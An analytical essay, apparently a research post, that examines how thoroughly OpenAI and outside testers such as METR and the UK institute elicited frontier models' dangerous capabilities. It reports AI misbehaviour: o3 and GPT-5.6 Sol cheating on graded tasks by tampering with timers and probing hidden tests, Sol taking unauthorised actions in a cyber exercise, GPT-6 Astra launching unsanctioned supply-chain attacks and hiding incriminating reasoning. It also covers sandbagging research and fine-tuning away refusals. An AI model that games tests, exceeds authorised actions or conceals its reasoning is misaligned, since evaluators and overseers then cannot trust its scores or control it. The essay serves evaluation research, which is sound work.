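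But OpenAI had promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, not to follow an industry standard. The promise set no minimum effort, so any serious attempt would have counted. Uncertainty about the best method is a reason to publish the method along with the result, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would run such tests on an older model and not on the newer ones.

OpenAI soon devised its own procedure for malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025. METR (2025) reviewed whether that procedure could show if an attacker might push the model past OpenAI's thresholds, and sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. The number of recommendations supports OpenAI's point that the method was unsettled, but the case also shows that a company without a settled method can still try one and ask outsiders to criticize it.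 The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

The second part of the reply, that OpenAI documents its practice openly, is easier to check, and it is inaccurate for fine-tuning. In its three cards for reasoning models, OpenAI didn't explain how it trained the fine-tuned GPT-4o or identify any test that used custom training of a newer model.

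OpenAI could have refuted the specific charge with one sentence confirming that it had fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini for a dangerous task. Instead, it reportedly talked about standards and best practice. It may have had reasons to keep such work private, or journalists may have cut the relevant sentence. Even so, the omission makes it more likely that OpenAI had no fine-tuned results for those models, but doesn't prove it. It is stronger evidence than a missing row in a system card because OpenAI was answering the accusation directly.

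### The reply that the checkpoints were nearly identical

A former technical employee, whom The Decoder doesn't name, called it bad practice to test checkpoints, the intermediate versions of models that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI had already disclosed this practice in its corrected o1 card, and the pseudonymous employee Roon had discussed it publicly in December 2024. The former employee could therefore have objected without inside knowledge, but may also have known of unpublished cases.

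OpenAI's reply here addresses the criticism directly, unlike its reply about standards. Testing a checkpoint instead of the release does little harm if the two are nearly identical. But OpenAI is not reported to have supplied measurements showing that they are. Its own figures for o1-preview count against the claim, since that model's coding score rose sharply between the near-final checkpoint and the release. The claim is more plausible for o3-mini, where OpenAI described the late changes as small and used the launched model for most tests.

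The employee's objection is too strict as a general rule. A model that scores far below a threshold can improve a lot in its last weeks without reaching it, so an early test with a wide margin may be enough. The rule is sound for models close to a threshold, and a company can't always tell in advance which models those will be.

The complaints also conflict to some extent. Testers who want two months with a model before launch will usually have to accept a version that is two months old by launch, unless the developer stops training and waits, and they may get only a few days if they insist on the final version. A developer can reduce this conflict by giving testers a long time with an early checkpoint and then repeating the quick tests on the released model.

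OpenAI's replies are in tension here. Automation may justify a shorter testing schedule, but the more of its testing OpenAI has automated, the easier it is to repeat those tests on the final model, which removes much of the excuse for relying on an earlier checkpoint.

### Statements since the spring of 2025

OpenAI has continued to give outside testers early versions of its models. *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that for GPT-5 the company gave assessors "early model checkpoints" and models with fewer mitigations. This disclosure was more open than the first o1 system card, and the access gave assessors a way around refusals. But the statement concerns outside assessments, which OpenAI describes as a supplement to its own Preparedness evaluations. It does not say which checkpoint OpenAI's own staff tested, or whether they had fine-tuned it for any dangerous task.

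On benchmarks that show customers how good a model is, OpenAI openly reports the best result it can get. Fortune (2026) found a disclaimer in the September announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the scores were "the maximum at any effort", and reported that they may differ slightly from what users get in ChatGPT. Some experts wondered whether OpenAI was rerunning tests under different conditions to raise its scores. Doing this would be good practice in a test of dangerous capability. But a maximum over effort settings doesn't include specialised training, so it would still fall short of the 2023 promise.

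Others have complained that some products have no published safety tests. Obsolete reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card the day before it published version 2, saying the model was not a frontier model. In 2026 *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post by outsiders, made a similar complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro. They found no public safety results for it. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested the model privately, but were willing to bet that any internal tests were less thorough than those for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had its own system card. They also thought it highly unlikely that the model posed catastrophic risks, largely because of safeguards such as the classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests.

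## What outside testers found

Outside organisations have tested many OpenAI models before launch, and their results partially check how well OpenAI elicited the models' capabilities. The results for o1 were not reassuring, because testers found that it often failed by using their tools wrongly, and none claimed to have found the limit of what it could do. Outside testers have had better access since, but they still depend on OpenAI for the model, the time to test it and the instructions for running it.

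### METR's test of o1

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1. It gave the model tools and a set of multi-step tasks, then compared its average score with those of people given fixed amounts of time. According to OpenAI's summary in the o1 system card, o1 seemed to do worse than an existing public model when METR used a simple scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per attempt.

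The new score also put o1 ahead of the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that comparison was uneven because Claude was still using the simple scaffold. Comparing o1's own scores across scaffolds is more useful. If METR had stopped after its first scaffold, it would have reported that o1 was weaker than a model already on the market.

METR didn't consider the better result a good upper bound on o1's abilities. Its first attempts to tailor the scaffold to o1 had raised the score significantly, so further work might raise it again. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 failed to use the tools correctly. METR also had no information about the tool-use formats o1 had learned in training. In addition, o1 solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve, which a weak model would be unlikely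 to do.

The problem seen in December had also come up in September, when METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

### What the spurious failures could hide

METR had been sorting failures by cause since at least its test of GPT-4o, when it classified 152 failed runs as "real", "spurious" or "tradeoff" mistakes. Roughly, a failure is spurious if it has a fixable cause, such as a badly formatted command, and doesn't show that the task is beyond the model.

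Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks. This figure is assumed, because OpenAI's summary doesn't give a success rate for o1. The agent fails the other 60%, and if 70% of those failures are spurious, they make up 42% of all tasks. If every spurious failure would otherwise have been a success, the agent's score would be

0.40 + (0.70 × 0.60) = 0.82, or 82%

The true gain would probably be smaller. After a bad command is fixed, the agent may still reach a part of the task that it can't do. If half of the repaired attempts succeeded, the score would be 61%. Some faults are also hard to fix from outside, because they may come from the model's training. METR's 70% was itself an estimate.

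Even 61% is 1.5 times the measured score, a difference that could change the rating of a model near a threshold. The model could score even higher than 82% if fine-tuning or a much better scaffold turned some of the real failures into successes.

### The American and British test of o1

The US and UK AI safety institutes, government bodies that work with OpenAI under what it calls voluntary agreements, also tested o1 before launch. They shared their first findings with OpenAI before the release, but the UK institute's post on the evaluation is dated 18 December 2024, 13 days after the launch and one day before OpenAI corrected its system card.

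In their joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the model as a pre-deployment version in one place and as a version released on 5 December in another. They probably tested a pre-deployment version, because they also say that it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public model. Having fewer safeguards is an advantage in a capability test.

The model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, as METR's checkpoint did. The institutes ran early versions of their tests on a separate development set of tasks, checked the results for faults, and adjusted the prompts and environments. They also gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. After a full run, they went back to the development set to fix more faults, then ran everything again. Because they made the repairs on separate tasks, they were less likely to tune the agent to the test itself.

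The US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 18, while o1-preview and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 14. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, o1 had scored lower than o1-preview. The institute's result supports the suspicion that those tests underestimated o1, though the challenges were different and the lead was small. o1 solved everything that o1-preview did plus four more. If the two models were equally capable, and each of those four challenges was as likely to be solved by only o1-preview as by only o1, all four would go to o1 by chance one time in 16.

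The agents could send up to 100 messages per attempt. The other models' scores levelled off before that limit, but o1 kept solving more challenges, so it might have done better with a higher limit. OpenAI's own tests had a lower limit.

o1 did less well in the UK institute's tests, which used 47 challenges the institute chose itself and also allowed ten attempts at each. o1 solved 79% of the challenges suited to a technical person without security training, against 90% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the next level, meant for someone with one to three years in the field, the report's summary gives both models 46%, but its detailed results give o1 36%. The lower figure is probably correct, because it appears twice in the body of the report. UK AISI considered o1 within the margin of error of the best models it had compared, so o1's ranking depended partly on which challenges the testers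 picked.

US AISI and UK AISI reported having access for "a limited period", whose length they don't give, and spending far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They expected real users to find techniques that they had missed. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking capabilities. It had tried only one type of agent, although frameworks that might have elicited better performance already existed. Its tests also included only two expert-level tasks and none at the level of a state's hackers, so even a perfect score would have revealed little about the most dangerous uses.

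There is less outside evidence on biology. Without external tools, o1 scored below human experts in every category of the US institute's question set except reading tables from research papers. UK AISI withheld its biology findings. Yet outside testing was most needed in biology, because a rating one level higher there would have blocked o1's release.

Another outside tester, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't share. Apollo could not see o1's hidden reasoning, so it had to prompt the model for short summaries of it. Apollo thought o1's scheming was unlikely to lead to catastrophe because the model's abilities as an agent did not appear sufficient, though it had not designed its tests to measure this directly. METR had found that it couldn't put a good upper bound on those abilities, which weakens Apollo's reassurance.

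### Access from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's launch in February 2025. It had more time with o3 and o4-mini that April. In the system card for the two models, OpenAI (2025) said that METR's work took 15 days and that it had shared some of its internal results to help METR interpret its own. That is longer than the few days that the Financial Times' sources described for o3, but testers may well have had different schedules.

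OpenAI also says in the card that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but METR's results came from earlier checkpoints. OpenAI doesn't explain why, though 15 days is little time to repeat a long evaluation on a second version.

METR found that o3 completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, and o4-mini completes half of those that take about an hour and a quarter. This task length is called the model's time horizon. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, the agent had to make a computation run faster on a graphics chip, and in 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer to record a very short running time. METR scored such runs as zero.

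o3's cheating raised the question of whether it might also hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in the model's outputs, but such behavior wouldn't necessarily be visible in them, and testers would probably need access to the model's internal reasoning to detect it reliably. METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But it warned that testing a model only after training provides limited assurance, and suggested that testers also evaluate models during development and account for known elicitation gaps.

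METR's assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025 was broader. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes and lists three dangers METR considered: automated AI research, a model copying itself and operating out of control, and sabotage. In its progress report that November, METR (2025) called this work "a big step forward" because it assessed the risk from near-future models as well as from GPT-5. OpenAI has said it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 and versions with fewer safeguards. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and a legal review.

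### Cheating and the test of GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 METR had much better access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex coding agent for outside assessors, the sort of practical information METR had lacked with o1. METR doesn't state how long it had access to the model.

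Even so, METR couldn't get a reliable measurement, because it caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its usual agent software. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. Its estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
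|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task if it had been unable to cheat, but counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Better elicitation might therefore have reduced the cheating and given METR a usable result.

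METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a model is far ahead of its rivals, but it isn't an independent check on OpenAI's elicitation, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests.

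METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had detected and reported the incidents. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is more pressing for the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so outside testers may learn less from reading it than they used to.

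### The UK institute's cyber tests in 2026

The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had much harder tests by 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average and completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate were 20%, a tester who had time for only three attempts would see no success about half the time (0.8^3), and might report that the model couldn't do it.

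In a later exercise, UK AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the institute switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for hacking, to measure the model's underlying capability. The institute also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

These are better conditions for elicitation than o1 had, but they caused an incident. While looking for a way into the simulated network, Sol took two actions the institute hadn't authorised. The institute had named several systems as out of bounds but hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed. To learn what a real attacker could achieve, testers have to give the model realistic tools, and a model this capable can put third parties at risk with them.

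UK AISI published its next test of an OpenAI model on 28 September 2026. It reported that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or a service that the target relies on.

The frequency of these attacks depends on both the model's skill and its willingness to exceed its instructions, and a change in either could explain the increase over earlier models. The frequency is a lower bound on Astra's capability, because a model must be able to carry out an attack to do so uninvited. It doesn't measure how often Astra would succeed if told to attack.

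*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, comes closer to a pure capability test. Irregular gave Astra real hacking objectives against current commercial software and hardware, without planting any weaknesses. Astra did much better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top tier. Irregular credits OpenAI's commitment to testing for the depth of its evaluation, so an evaluation of a less willing developer's model could have been shallower.

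### What outsiders can establish on OpenAI's terms

The accounts above describe very different terms of access. A dash means that they don't give the detail.

| Test | Version | Time or number of runs | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o1 | Earlier checkpoint | – | No information about tool formats |
| US and UK institutes, o1 | Pre-release version | "Limited period" | Some planned safeguards missing |
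| METR, GPT-4.5 | Earlier checkpoint | Received one week before release | – |
| METR, o3 and o4-mini | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Some of OpenAI's internal results |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | – | Raw reasoning and a setup guide |
| UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 122 runs across seven models | Cyber classifiers off, live internet |
| UK institute, GPT-6 Astra | – | – | Simulation |

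An early checkpoint, a short deadline and missing tool formats all tend to lower a model's score, so outside tests are better at showing that a developer's rating is too low than at confirming it. A high score can also mislead if the model cheated or if later training removed the ability.

None of these tests showed that OpenAI had rated a model too low. This is some evidence that its ratings were not far too low, because a model far above a threshold would probably have done alarming things even in a hurried test. But agreement between OpenAI and its outside testers is weaker evidence when they all test unfinished versions of the same model. OpenAI, METR and the two institutes all had trouble with how early versions of o1 followed instructions or used tools, so they could all have underestimated it for the same reason.

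These accounts also don't describe any outside tester fine-tuning an OpenAI model for a dangerous task. METR named fine-tuning as one of the things that might have raised o1's score. The outside tests therefore can't replace the tests OpenAI promised in 2023.

Two of the three handicaps are easy for a developer to remove. A guide to the tool formats takes almost no work, and OpenAI now provides one. A developer can also send testers the launch candidate when it is ready so they can repeat their quickest tests. Giving testers more time is harder, since it may mean delaying a launch. Alternatively, developers could stop tying outside tests to launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, OpenAI and three other developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, along with the models' raw reasoning and a range of non-public information. This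 kind of assessment can find a dangerous ability before a model has a release date.

OpenAI also has some control over what outsiders publish. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses access and computing credits that the companies provide. By late October 2026, its published list included no capability report on Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, although it had published one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of the Sol report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public material, and METR advises the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

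## Experiments on how much better elicitation adds

Some studies of the elicitation gap found that better elicitation gave no reliable gain, while others found that it accounted for most of a model's ability. The gap tends to be large when a model refuses, hides a skill or hasn't learned to work as an agent, and small when its developer has already trained it heavily on similar tasks. The closest match to the tests OpenAI promised in 2023 is one it ran on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025.

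### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and OpenAI can't withdraw it after release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a technically skilled attacker with good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect data on dangerous tasks, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could add a lot of training to an existing model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch.

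The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then trained it on web research and biology questions, with extra data on troubleshooting laboratory work, its weakest area. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. They used the model's highest reasoning setting throughout. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that area and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

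| Test | Human benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the benchmark | Lower |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above the benchmark | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% (median expert) | Below the benchmark | Lower |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the benchmark | Lower |
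| Professional hacking challenges | None | Slight gain from training, within the margin of error | Three points lower |
| Simulated network break-ins, without hints | None | 0% | Also 0% |

The biology scores rose substantially, but much of the rise came from removing refusals. On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to training the model not to refuse and to the browsing tool, so the specialised data accounts for a smaller share. This is in OpenAI's favour, because its ordinary Preparedness evaluations already use models that don't refuse.

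In hacking, the original model never refused, and browsing helped little. Even after training, the agent didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing advanced the task in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too early. The team also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

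They estimated what more attempts would do as well. The usual pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model often fails the same way twice, so they used

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α adjusts for the similarity between attempts. With α equal to 1, this is the ordinary formula. With a lower α, each further attempt adds less. They calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could afford that many, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't. The authors call this a naive estimate.

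### What the reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on protocol troubleshooting and built a new test from protocols that aren't available online.

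The main unresolved issue was what would count as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it made a "holistic" judgement. OpenAI later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how far it was from High. OpenAI also asked METR to remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft on this subject, because it considers drafts confidential.

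Another urgent request was to use stronger scaffolding in all the evaluations. OpenAI declined because it had tested some scaffolding elsewhere and expected limited gains from full reruns. That expectation may well be right, but the test still combined strong training with fairly simple scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues list those scaffolds and their small training sets among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. OpenAI calls the hacking scores likely lower bounds, and it is safer to describe the biology scores the same way, although the model card says the biology tests were designed to probe the "upper-bound capabilities" of gpt-oss.

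Here too, the evaluations used different checkpoints. The team tested a near-final checkpoint "that has similar final capabilities", whereas the model card used the release version. The fine-tuned model beats o3 by one point on tacit knowledge in the paper, but o3 is still ahead in the card. One point could easily be noise, but it would have mattered if the model had been a point from a threshold.

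### What the study shows about the 2023 promise

The gpt-oss work shows that, at least by 2025, OpenAI could test fine-tuned models much as it had promised. OpenAI also tried the method on o4-mini, a model it hosts, and gave the reviewers preliminary results and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned version. Keeping a model's weights private therefore didn't technically prevent such a test. These materials don't show whether OpenAI had run this test before it launched o4-mini in April.

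The experiments also don't prove that OpenAI could have done the same for o1 in 2024. But the team used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and OpenAI presumably had some version of that system when it trained o1. The hacking data came from public competitions, some of them years old. Cost and staff time were probably larger obstacles than a lack of technology.

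OpenAI called the fine-tuning "resource-intensive" and gave this as its reason for asking outsiders to review its work rather than repeat it. Wallace and colleagues don't say what OpenAI spent, but the attacker's assumed budget of $1 million gives a rough sense of scale. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. A cost of that order would be hard to justify for every minor update, but easier for a new flagship.

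The results are much less informative about o1 or o3. OpenAI compared a specially trained gpt-oss with an o3 that had no such training. This is a cautious way to judge gpt-oss, because even its worst-case version mostly performed worse than a model that OpenAI had rated below High. But the comparison doesn't show how much the same training would have improved o3.

A modest gain from fine-tuning might have changed o3's rating. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations, with ProtocolQA the exception. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which uses a related model, as High in biology. But any further gain could have been small, because the version of o3 in the biology comparison already answered without refusing and could browse, the two things that helped gpt-oss most.

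o1 may have had more to gain in hacking. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that their hacking training added so little, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent. The o1 checkpoint that OpenAI tested was known to have trouble with instructions and formats, so further training might have fixed failures that gpt-oss no longer had. Only a fine-tuned o1 could have settled this.

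### Recovering abilities that experimenters had hidden

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tests elicitation on models with a known hidden ability, because nobody knows the true limit of an ordinary model. The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

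Because the score with the password is known, the success of a method is easy to calculate:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

In a hypothetical example, a password-locked model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it, and 50% without it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has then recovered 80% of the hidden ability. This share can't be calculated for a model such as o1, because nobody knows the equivalent of its score with the password.

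*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that fine-tuning could recover hidden performance with surprisingly few examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one group of problems could also unlock others, including skills locked with a different password. Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

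Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but stayed below its own best performance, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. In a task of explaining errors in code, even good examples left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. If testers have no good examples but can recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often works, provided the model sometimes produces an answer worth rewarding. That condition is a serious limitation for dangerous tasks that no human expert can demonstrate.

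Prompting needs no training data or access to the weights, but testers have to find a prompt that works, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Fine-tuning can succeed even if nobody finds such a prompt, but it needs either good examples or a reliable way to grade answers.

More recent work suggests that the 2024 test was fairly easy. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting and further training each easily recover abilities hidden with prompts or passwords. Success at recovering them may therefore show that the abilities were poorly hidden more than that the method was strong. For this reason, the paper develops models that resist both approaches better. The researchers also had to make sure that these models still had the hidden ability, because a model that has lost a skill scores as badly as one that hides it.

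Some test models hide an ability more deeply by learning different internal representations, as well as different answers, for when the password is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests one of these alongside an ordinary password-locked model and reports that supplying the beginning of the model's answer recovers part of the suppressed ability without training. Partial recovery is a useful warning, but testers' scores would still be too low.

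OpenAI's reasoning models weren't password-locked, and there is no evidence that o1 deliberately hid its hacking ability. The experiments are most relevant to cases where a model may have a skill but not show it because of formatting problems. A plausible example is o3-mini's score of zero on reproducing engineers' code changes, which OpenAI suspected was due to confusion over tool formats.

### Gains from post-training, scaffolds and thinking time

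METR (2024) compared versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including programming, server repair and research questions. With the same simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% and the June 2023 release on 30%. METR then added better tools, improved the prompts and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

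OpenAI's post-training therefore added about three times as much as METR's work on the agent, and roughly as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold. This suggests that the checkpoint can matter more than the scaffold in tests on unfinished models, at least early in post-training. The gain between two late checkpoints should usually be much smaller than the gain from a raw model to a finished one.

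METR's own results may be too low, because it tried only some of the available techniques and had no access to the weights. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 25-point rise may be too large. Two popular public scaffolds that METR ran did noticeably worse than its simplest one, so more elaborate software doesn't guarantee better elicitation. A slight change of scaffold later made a big difference with o1, so the small gain for GPT-4 can't be assumed to hold for other models.

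Reasoning models have another setting that testers can get wrong, which is how much the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-120b at different levels of this setting, all from the same released weights.

| Benchmark | Low effort, no tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
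| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, Elo rating) | 1595 | 2463 | 2622 |

Raising the reasoning effort nearly tripled the score on Humanity's Last Exam, added 42 points in mathematics, and raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 47.9% to 62.4%. These are public benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capability, so the gains may not carry over to such tests. But changing this setting takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning, so there is little excuse for leaving it low in a Preparedness evaluation.

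More computing power doesn't always help, however. In the gpt-oss study, having several copies of the model answer a biology question and taking the most common answer didn't improve the score. Agents may also leave much of their budget unused. The forum post *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* reports that agents with larger budgets used more resources in total but a smaller share of their budget, so it tests scaffolds that push agents to use the rest. A system card that gives only the maximum budget can therefore overstate the resources the agent used.

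It is difficult to compare a better prompt with a longer training run when studies report their gains on different tests. In a writeup on forecasting such improvements, Eli and Joel describe a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute that the plain model would need to match the improved one / training compute it actually had

A gain of 5 means the improvement raises performance as much as five times the training compute would. Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework called for new tests after effective compute had more than doubled, so by analogy a tool or scaffold with a gain above 2 should also prompt new tests, even if the weights haven't changed. By its own account, the writeup contains a lot of guesswork, and the gain from any one method will differ between tasks.

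### Whether fine-tuned tests suit hosted models

Testing a fine-tuned version may overstate the danger of a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers, where most customers can't retrain it. OpenAI can also watch for misuse, block accounts and add safeguards after launch, none of which would work on downloaded weights. If a model reached High only after fine-tuning, OpenAI might delay or restrict a product because of an ability that most customers couldn't use.

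OpenAI's researchers followed this reasoning in the gpt-oss study when they used a helpful-only o3 for the biology comparison, to approximate the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also ties elicitation to the resources of the expected attackers, and version 2 of OpenAI's framework ties fine-tuning to their access. I think this is a good argument when applied to ordinary customers.

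But fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a prompt alone could unlock. In the password experiments, anyone with the right prompt could use the hidden ability, and fine-tuning exposed it to testers who didn't know that prompt. Testing a fine-tuned model may therefore reveal abilities that customers will unlock after launch with a jailbreak or a better prompt. The evidence is strongest when there is very little training. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one must come mostly from skills the model already had. A long run of reinforcement learning, like the one on gpt-oss, may also add new skills, so its result is harder to apply to a hosted model.

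The risk of theft is a stronger reason for the longer run. METR pointed out that outsiders could enhance a model after an evaluation, particularly if they stole the weights. A thief could then do roughly what Wallace and colleagues did. This would take money, expertise and a successful break-in, so it is a realistic threat from states and a few very capable groups, but not from most criminals.

Assuming that nobody will steal the weights is also circular. If OpenAI leaves out fine-tuning because it assumes the weights are safe, the model may score below High and not receive the protection against theft that a High rating requires, which makes the assumption less reliable. A test that helps decide how well to guard the weights should therefore assume that someone might steal them.

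Fine-tuning services give some customers a legal way to retrain a hosted model. METR used OpenAI's service in its GPT-4 study, but the service was weaker than full access because it supported only training on examples and, METR thought, probably adjusted only part of the model. The company running such a service can also screen the training data. This answer applies only to models that customers can fine-tune, and the fairest test would use the same service those customers have.

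Better scaffolds will probably appear after any launch. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation, and notes that the UK institute treats individual results as snapshots. A fine-tuned score doesn't include the gains from later scaffolds, so the prospect of those gains is a better argument for a safety margin and repeated tests than for fine-tuning. OpenAI can still respond to a new scaffold when it hosts the model.

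OpenAI could deal with much of the disagreement by reporting two scores. It could use one, measured with the access customers have, to choose safeguards for the product, and the other, measured after fine-tuning, to decide how to protect the model's weights. Since fine-tuning is expensive, OpenAI could reserve the second test for models near a threshold, as o3 was in biology.
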